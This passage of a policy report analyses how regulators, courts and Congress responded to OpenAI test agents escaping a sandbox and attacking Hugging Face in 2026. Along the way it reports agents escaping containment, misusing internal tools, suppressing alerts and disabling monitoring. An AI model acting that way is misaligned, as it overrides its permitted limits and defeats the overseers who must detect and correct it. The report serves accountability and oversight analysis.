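- **September 2024.** The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration fined Cruise $1.5 million for crash reports that omitted the dragging. Cruise also had to report for at least two years on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations, and to meet the agency every quarter.
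- **November 2024.** Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine and accepted a three-year agreement under which prosecutors would drop the charge if it behaved, with yearly reports on its compliance.

These fines total about $2.1 million. That can hardly have mattered to General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. The suspension mattered much more, because Cruise never got its California driverless permits back. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. Cruise had been losing large sums before the crash and might have failed anyway, but by then Waymo had had more than a year to expand without competition from Cruise.

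When Cruise's business ended, the new reporting duties also had very little left to cover, so the case is weak evidence that stopping a company leads to lasting oversight. There is strong evidence in it that a permit lets officials stop a company quickly.

### Why a permit makes delay expensive for the company

A company whose permit is suspended loses money every week it spends arguing with investigators. Alder, the invented company with the bookkeeping agent, lost nothing by refusing to give its reviewers the previous year's logs. Suppose instead that Alder needed a state permit to test agents, and that the state suspended the permit at a cost to the company of $200,000 a week. A thirty-week argument over the logs would cost Alder $6 million. It would probably hand them over on the first day, unless they contained something worse than the incident under investigation.

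If the state has to sue, Alder can keep testing during those thirty weeks and pay only its lawyers. Nothing stops until the state persuades a judge, so a slow case favours the company. A permit would shift the burden of delay to the company, which holds most of the evidence.

Permits also have drawbacks. An agency that suspends a safe company by mistake does real damage and faces few consequences for the error. A permit also does not guarantee that the agency understands what it has approved. The commission, for example, extended Cruise's service less than eight weeks before the crash. The DMV depended on Cruise for its evidence, and might have waited longer for the full video if another agency had not told it about the dragging.

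A suspension would be harder to enforce against an AI developer because anyone can see a driverless taxi on the street, but a forbidden training run looks like any other computing from outside the building. AI companies need some permits, for example to build data centres and run large generators, but those permits concern construction and pollution, so an official could not lawfully withhold one because a company's agents had escaped from a sandbox.

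### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. For much of the year, it sought assurance from the attorneys general of Delaware and California that they would not object. Both protect charitable assets and could have gone to court to stop the plan, because the nonprofit that controlled the business was a Delaware corporation with its assets in California.

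Delay put money at risk here too, because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had agreed to a $40 billion investment that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI had originally planned to remove the business from the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the offices of both attorneys general. The offices let the revised plan proceed on 28 October. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta described a year and a half of investigation and extensive negotiations, and said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

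Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, announced the main conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the returns to shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation. Its chair may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be a member of it.
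- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Delaware receives advance notice of significant changes to how OpenAI is governed.

Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of a POLITICO report, describes OpenAI's agreement with California as binding and the committee as reviewing each model's safety and security. None of the assessors OpenAI admitted a year later has a power like the committee's. But the committee consists of OpenAI's own directors, so the two states strengthened a check inside the company without giving themselves a say over releases.

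It is unclear whether the committee used its power in 2026. OpenAI said it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised, and did not mention an order from the committee. The committee could still have influenced the decision, because executives who know that directors can halt a release have reason to withdraw it first. The announced conditions did not require the committee to publish its decisions, so outsiders have no reliable way to tell.

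The power to halt releases was also of little use against the July breach, since OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the attack.

The attorneys general had most of their bargaining power before 28 October 2025, because OpenAI could not safely close its deal without them. After that date, they would have had to prove that it had broken a particular promise. The title page of Bonta's 2026 lawsuit cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law. These laws probably gave him more room than the restructuring conditions, which he did not use as the basis for the suit. The defendants include the Foundation, the nonprofit that Bonta had insisted should stay in charge.

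### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in early September 2026 and served a subpoena on 30 September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI and its models. Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

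The California Department of Justice calls the breach of Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The department argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with their usual safeguards removed, in an environment it knew or should have known was flawed.

The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In September, OpenAI had published only six reports of misbehaviour. OpenAI would find it difficult to dismiss the higher figure because it reportedly came from the company. However, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Depending on the definition, an agent putting a file on a public website and the attack by 700 agents on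 Hugging Face might each count as one incident.

**Misleading assurances.** OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. California alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, adds that OpenAI allegedly failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, though it lets them decide much of the content. If a company tells customers that it follows such a policy and doesn't, deception law may give the state another way to enforce it. A drawback is that other developers may respond by promising less.

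On 1 October, an OpenAI spokesman said the company looked forward to giving Bonta's office information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California's complaint, filed 47 days after the subpoena, describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports the charge that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

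OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Both accounts could be accurate, because briefings don't replace records. The company decides what a briefing covers, and investigators may not know what to ask about. Cruise's staff also briefed officials promptly, but the officials still didn't learn the most important fact.

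The complaint is a work of advocacy, and it simplifies the record in places. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. But OpenAI says its staff began stopping the test runs on 19 July, before Hugging Face told them about its evidence. The discrepancy won't decide the case, but OpenAI's lawyers will presumably point it out.

### What the state wants and what it has to prove

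The state is asking for an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, and the return of money or property obtained through unfair practices. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

With two named defendants and 80 incidents, the penalties would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the judge counted every misleading statement to a consumer as a violation. California courts have counted violations in a similar way. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 communications.

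The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that any customer relied on them or lost money. OpenAI could argue that its remarks about research were contributions to a public debate, which get more legal protection than advertising. Nike made a similar argument about its statements on working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and California's Supreme Court rejected it in 2002. That precedent helps Bonta, though a promise of "appropriate safeguards" may be too vague for a judge to call false.

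The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. A public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. According to Reuters, the state argues that OpenAI disrupted local organisations and services and so impeded Californians' use of their property. But the best-known victims are outside California. Hugging Face is based in New York, the programmers' wiki is German and the government health statistics portal is Australian. The state will need to identify Californian victims or make a persuasive case that many Californians remain at risk.

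The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* describes public nuisance as an unusual approach in Florida's separate suit over ChatGPT. California courts have extended public nuisance law before, with mixed results. Local governments sued paint manufacturers in 2000 and eventually won a ruling that the companies had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The case ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. But in 2021, after a long trial, an Orange County judge rejected nuisance claims against four makers of opioid painkillers.

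Because an injunction governs future conduct, the state must also show that the danger continues. OpenAI lists the safeguards it has added since July. Bonta points to OpenAI's report in early October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Headwaters Wire, citing the complaint, reports that the training pause OpenAI announced on 25 September ended on 1 October. If so, the pause had been over for four weeks when 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep it in place. Unlike Cruise with its suspension, OpenAI could end the pause without anyone's permission.

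A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was due in mid-December at the earliest. No court had ruled on the allegations when Bonta filed them.

### Is OpenAI being singled out?

OpenAI has publicly replied that Bonta appears to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The complaint has some merit, since California has sued only OpenAI, although Anthropic's models broke into three organisations and Meta and Google have also had incidents. OpenAI also told Myrow that it had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach.

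Still, California could reasonably start with OpenAI, because its case was the worst. The attack on Hugging Face was much larger than anything the other companies have disclosed, and staff had noticed agents misusing the internal software store weeks earlier. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was also examining Anthropic.

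The argument could also hurt OpenAI in court. If every major developer had recognised that agents might do this, OpenAI will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the incident. In July OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI also called the attack a "warning shot" and described it as evidence of what capable agents can do without proper safeguards. Bonta can quote that statement to support his own account of the cause. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed that a frank statement can help the other side.

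California has a financial reason to hesitate. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A court order that slows OpenAI down may also reduce the state's tax revenue. Attorney General Bonta sued anyway, but concern about revenue could affect how hard the state presses for strict settlement terms.

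### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Other states moved sooner than California, though with weaker measures. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led 15 states in writing to Altman. Her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight". The letter directed OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion and suggested that the company might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter doesn't reveal any information by itself, but it makes deleting relevant messages much riskier for the company that receives it.

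The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August, more than five weeks before Bonta's. The coalition's publicly named members, including Texas and Utah, have Republican attorneys general, and Bonta is a Democrat, so the breach has drawn in prosecutors from both parties even though President Trump opposes state regulation of AI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. A senior official confirmed the investigation on 30 September. In *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, Singh calls it the first official American enforcement action concerning rogue AI agents. Myrow presents it as a response to the Hugging Face breach, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The breach may therefore have broadened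 or publicised an existing inquiry rather than started a new one.

The FTC can demand records from several companies at once, which would be the best way to test OpenAI's claim that the whole industry has this problem. But FTC investigations can take years, and much of what companies give the agency stays confidential.

### Speed, information and remedy

| | Cruise's permits | OpenAI's restructuring | California's lawsuit |
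|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Suspension 22 days after the crash | Conditions after about 18 months of talks | Filed 118 days after OpenAI admitted its part; judgment possibly years away |
| Information | Full video after 11 days; a detailed inquiry within four months | What the states asked for while OpenAI needed their consent | Few internal records so far, by the state's account; compulsory disclosure as the case proceeds |
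| Remedy | An immediate stop | A committee that can halt releases | Possible court orders, repayment and penalties |
| During the dispute | Driverless cars stayed off the road | The deal had to wait | Testing and training can continue |

The DMV acted quickly because legislators and regulators had already settled who decides whether a driverless car may use the road. Attorney General Bonta has to apply laws that weren't written for AI to a sandbox escape, but those laws also let him act on conduct that no permit covers, including what a company tells the public.

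Federal criminal law already forbids breaking into computers, but a conviction generally requires intent. Prosecutors would have to show that someone at OpenAI intended the intrusion. So far, the evidence suggests that staff failed to stop an intrusion they had not planned. A civil case about inadequate safeguards fits those facts better.

### What a court could order

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit could produce an order to improve monitoring and other safeguards, as well as a fuller account of what happened. The account could come before any order, because the state can demand internal messages and question employees under oath during discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

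Bonta's office could ask the on-call staff why they advised on 27 June that the test did not need to stop, and whom they told. It could also question the executives who had dismissed two employees' warnings about monitoring. No outside assessor at OpenAI has had a mandate to ask such questions. A judge may keep trade secrets sealed, so the public might see only part of the answers. If the parties settle early, the questioning may never happen, so Bonta will have to weigh a quick promise of better safeguards against evidence about why the old ones failed.

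A court order could go beyond the agreements OpenAI has signed. The Unfair Competition Law lets a judge issue any order necessary to prevent further unfair practices. A judge who found for the state might appoint an independent monitor who could read OpenAI's internal messages and interview any employee without the company's approval. The judge might also forbid cyber tests with safeguards off until the monitor had approved the sandbox, and set deadlines for telling victims.

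OpenAI could write the same terms into a contract with METR, but it could refuse any of them, and if it broke them, METR's main recourse would be to complain or leave. A company that defies a court order risks being held in contempt and fined until it obeys, and it cannot end the arrangement when public attention fades. A settlement can provide some of these protections without a trial if the parties ask the judge to turn it into a judgment, though OpenAI would then have a say in the terms.

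How well an order works depends on its details. In 2012 the FTC required Facebook to undergo outside privacy assessments every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, which found the company's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period Facebook had learned that a researcher had passed data on millions of its users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, but PwC's assessment missed this. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking the order. A Californian order would need to specify who selects the monitor and what the monitor must examine.

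It would also need a technical standard, because "test your models safely" is too vague for a company to obey or a judge to enforce, and few judges could write a standard without help. METR's October proposal for assessing a developer's models could supply part of one, but METR works with OpenAI and might not want its methods to become the terms of a court order against a partner.

Before trial, the state could seek some restrictions through a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. California's Supreme Court held in 1983 that when a statute provides for injunctions and a public body is reasonably likely to win, courts should presume that the public would suffer more from delay than the defendant would from the order. The defendant can rebut that presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, which OpenAI would surely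 claim if the order stopped its training runs. A narrower order against running cyber tests without safeguards would be easier for the state to defend and would give OpenAI a reason to want the case resolved quickly.

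## Legislation and voluntary accords after an incident

California is suing OpenAI under laws not written with AI agents in mind. A new statute could require every large developer to give auditors access and report escapes, including developers that have not yet had a serious escape. Members of Congress had a bill of this kind ready in July 2026, when OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, but by early December the House had not voted on it. In the meantime, the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

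It would be easy to treat all of this as a response to the breach, but much of it had started earlier.

| Measure | When it started | Position in early December 2026 | Likely effect of the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Early 2025 | Law, signed after the breach | Possibly easier passage |
| Utah HB 286 | By February 2026 | Dead, though its author plans to bring it back | None on its defeat |
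| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in May 2026 | Law, signed before the breach became public | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft of 4 June 2026 | No House vote | More attention, little change to the text |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Signed by six companies | Probably large |
| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | November 2026 | More than two dozen members | Probably large |

### A bill written before the breach

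The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much longer proposal. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined safety rules for frontier developers with research funding, workforce programmes and a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the two representatives split it up. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July.

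The sponsors' official summary of the bill, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. The sponsors must have settled the bill's main provisions before they could have known what OpenAI's agents had done.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors immediately used the breach to argue for the bill. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored it, said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that this was exactly the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The sequence fits Kingdon's account of policymaking, in which a finished proposal waits for a problem.

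One provision became stricter over the summer. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the June draft gave developers 15 days to report most safety incidents. The July bill cut that to 72 hours. New York had already chosen 72 hours, so the sponsors more likely copied New York than reacted to OpenAI.

The July bill is also weaker because it drops the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that it gives them no way to report a violation. An employee could still report an incident confidentially, as the bill allows any member of the public to do, but that provision would not stop her employer from dismissing her. OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers since July, which makes the omission look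 worse.

### Who would have to do what

The bill uses California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Duties increase with a company's size, measured over the previous three years, and companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue and spending on AI development | Main duties |
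|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model it releases; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a compliance audit every year; register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Undergo continuous assessment by a licensed organisation, with a report at least every six months |

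A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That will become a problem if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. A heavily funded laboratory with almost no sales would also escape the audits.

An auditor checks whether a large developer follows its own safety framework, while a licensed organisation also judges whether a very large developer's framework is good enough. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026), the developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to the records, systems and staff it reasonably needs, though the developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or remove anything from the building. The developer may also redact the published report,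 but must justify each redaction and send the government an unredacted copy.

A developer would find the licensed organisation harder to influence. It sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes first. It must also describe any serious limit on what it could see. Its mandate includes governance and the internal use of models. An organisation with that mandate could have asked OpenAI's on-call staff why they let the test continue on 27 June, which METR could not do.

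An assessor's task under the bill would also be much harder than an auditor's. The bill treats a risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. The assessor would have to weigh, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, and the bill gives no method for doing this. This standard also seems to allow a more useful model to be more dangerous.

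Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, published in Accounting Today, that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen. The July breach supports his argument, because OpenAI's repair of its software store wiped the agents' first message board, and an auditor who arrived the next spring would have depended on whatever logs the company had kept.

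### If the bill had been law in July

California requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, and the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the Act's four reporting triggers require no harm. The Act would almost certainly have required a report of the Hugging Face breach.

The reporting period starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If that happened on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, a report was due on 23 July. The requirement would have achieved little, because OpenAI told the public on 21 July anyway.

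The bill might have made more difference in June. If the message board that responders found on 27 June counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had until 30 June to report it, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and a company that thought the test could safely continue would have been very unlikely to report the message board as a critical incident. The regulations would need to clarify whether cases like this count, preferably with examples.

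A prompt report would not have informed the public either, because the reports are confidential. Congress would receive only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2028. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue over violations, which carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill sets the same thresholds of injury and damage for such a risk as California's statute does. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The government would learn about many more incidents than it could stop. Officials would have struggled, for example, to justify a suspension over stolen passwords and code.

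### Federal rules and state laws

The most heated argument has been over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach a ban to the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

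The three-year freeze in the June draft revived the dispute. Sacha Haworth of the watchdog group Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

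Section 9 of the July bill is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the section's targets, although a lawyer could argue that the word "new" exempts existing laws. General laws would still apply, including those Bonta used to sue OpenAI.

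On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may advance the bill without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

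A federal floor can be hard to apply because laws can be strict in different ways. Suppose a state required developers to report an incident within 24 hours, but only if somebody was hurt. The federal bill would allow 72 hours but also cover incidents that hurt nobody, so neither law would be clearly "more protective". A court might have to compare them provision by provision. Trahan had not published the bill's full text by the end of November, so it is unclear who would decide.

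Industry sees little point in a federal law that leaves state laws in place. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one standard for all 50 states. His association's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure is based on the association's own assumptions.

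OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and in September it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Its support helps the bill's sponsors, who can tell doubtful colleagues that the company most affected accepts it. But OpenAI backed a version that would have replaced several state laws with one federal law. Its response to Trahan's revision will be a much better test of how much oversight it will accept.

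### The states before and after July

Months before the breach, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work at Google, proposed a frontier safety bill, HB 286. It used the same 10^26 threshold as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it unfixable. The bill died in the Senate.

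In May, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which covers transparency and accountability for the largest models. It became law before the public knew of the breach. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 became law afterwards, but legislators had been working on both since early 2025. In their 2025 versions, SB 813 would have set up independent bodies to certify AI developers' safety, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. The two bills complement the federal proposal because compulsory audits require someone to check the auditors. Section 9 might still displace parts of SB 813. It should affect AB 1405 less, because that bill mainly regulates auditors and Section 9 protects developers.

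This sequence is weak evidence that the breach led to state legislation. A frontier bill failed in Utah before the breach, and two AI bills passed in California after it. But another bill had already passed in Illinois before the breach, and California had enacted SB 53 the previous year. Party control explains the pattern at least as well, since a letter from Trump's White House can stop a bill in a Republican legislature but might even help one in California.

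Utah may soon provide a better comparison. In June, Fiefia won a primary for the state Senate against a sitting Republican senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), so the White House's opposition evidently did not destroy his support among Republican voters. He plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). If much the same bill passes there despite the same opposition, there will be a stronger case that the breach helped it pass.

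### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The accord is not legally binding. Congress did not enact it, and no agency can fine a company for breaking it. A signatory could change auditors, narrow an auditor's access or leave the accord altogether. The only legal risk is indirect, since a state attorney general could sue a company for falsely claiming to comply.

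The administration had already sought voluntary checks before the breach. Shortly before the June draft appeared, Trump signed an executive order asking some companies to let the government review their frontier models for 30 days before release, according to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The breach and the pauses in training that followed probably explain why the companies went further in September and accepted outside auditors.

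The accord has had some effect. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI linked its November agreements with four assessors to the accord. Those agreements also show how little the accord requires, since a company can apparently satisfy it while deciding which employees an assessor may speak to.

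Supporters of voluntary accords have a good precedent in the May 2024 Seoul summit, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Sixteen months later, California legally required large developers to publish such frameworks. Legislators found this easier to require because companies were already doing it and could less easily call it impossible. Audits could follow the same path. The FRONTIER Act tells auditors to use "generally accepted auditing approaches", but hardly any exist yet for frontier AI. Assessors working under the accord could develop some.

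The argument against a voluntary accord is that it lets politicians respond to a scandal without passing a law. A legislator who would rather not vote on AI can say that the companies have agreed to audits and deserve time to carry them out. Trump vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI. The public may also lose interest before anyone can tell whether the audits are any good.

Both effects are plausible, and they can occur together. The accord did not satisfy everyone, since within two months Bonta had sued OpenAI and Trahan had toughened her bill. But a White House ceremony was unlikely to reassure either of them. The accord could do more to relieve pressure on Republicans, whose votes any federal law will need while Trump is president. If Obernolte and his colleagues now ask for time to see how voluntary audits work, the critics will have been largely right.

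### Why the House did not vote

The bill's first obstacle was procedural. The House referred it to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, but neither holds a leadership role there, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, so they could not schedule a hearing. On 16 September Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan push for House leaders to act immediately on AI. The next day Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". He hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December. By then Trahan was rewriting the bill, which made a vote on the July version unlikely.

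The rivalry between committees may get worse. Some Democrats have suggested a select committee on AI for the new Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled it out, but incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. A select committee could examine an incident as a whole, whereas existing committees might divide it into a cybersecurity problem, a consumer problem and a research problem. But it would need time to hire staff and agree on its powers.

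Money is another obstacle to the FRONTIER Act. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the bill, doubts that a Congress driven by money and Trump will pass it in a meaningful form. In 2025, AI investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, backed the political fund Leading the Future with more than $100 million, partly to oppose a patchwork of state AI laws. Although OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, the industry's political spending may not help pass it.

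Another objection is that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and even the bill's sponsors promise that it will keep America competitive. The objection is reasonable for the emergency orders, which could stop a company's best model for months. It is much weaker for a yearly audit or a 72-hour report, which would cost very little for companies that spend tens of billions of dollars.

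Fear of China can also speed up legislation when the proposal restricts China. In November a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales led members of both parties to seek tighter export controls in the annual defence bill. Jeffries and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, both supported adding them. The Hugging Face breach has produced no such agreement between party leaders.

Lack of time does not fully explain why the FRONTIER Act stalled. On the day of Trahan and Beyer's appeal, the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill to make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, though Senate Democrats later blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). On 1 December the House gave final approval to a large reform of construction permits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform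 Bill* (2026). Unlike the FRONTIER Act, that reform had Trump's strong support and followed years of negotiation.

### What voters were asked about

The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

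That number is striking, but it is weak evidence of concern about the breach because the question combined AI with data centres. Voters worried about electricity bills, jobs or escaped agents could all have given the same answer. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. These are better evidence of what motivated people, since voters were deciding on something specific, and data centres affect local power bills, water and land whether or not an agent leaves its sandbox.

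Many Americans already wanted more AI regulation before July. In an Annenberg survey from earlier in 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans. The breach probably increased this demand, but measuring by how much would require polls from before and after July with separate questions about AI safety.

Candidates also combined the issues. William Lawrence, a Democrat elected in Michigan, campaigned mainly against a local data centre but also called for a pause in AI development. Combining the issues can help safety legislation by attracting voters who would never read a report on the breach. It can also draw Congress's effort away from safety, because a member who promised lower electricity bills can keep that promise without requiring audits of AI developers.

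### Congressional inquiries

In early September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a Senate inquiry into OpenAI's part in the breach, Axios reported. The inquiry was a more direct response to the breach than anything voters did, and it showed that interest extended beyond Democrats. Hawley will be in the minority from January, so he will need Democratic chairs to help him compel evidence.

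The 20 House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in October could only ask for answers. From January, their party's committee chairs will be able to subpoena documents and testimony. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats and outside groups have signalled that AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents will be on the oversight agenda, though it will compete with Nvidia's chip sales and government surveillance.

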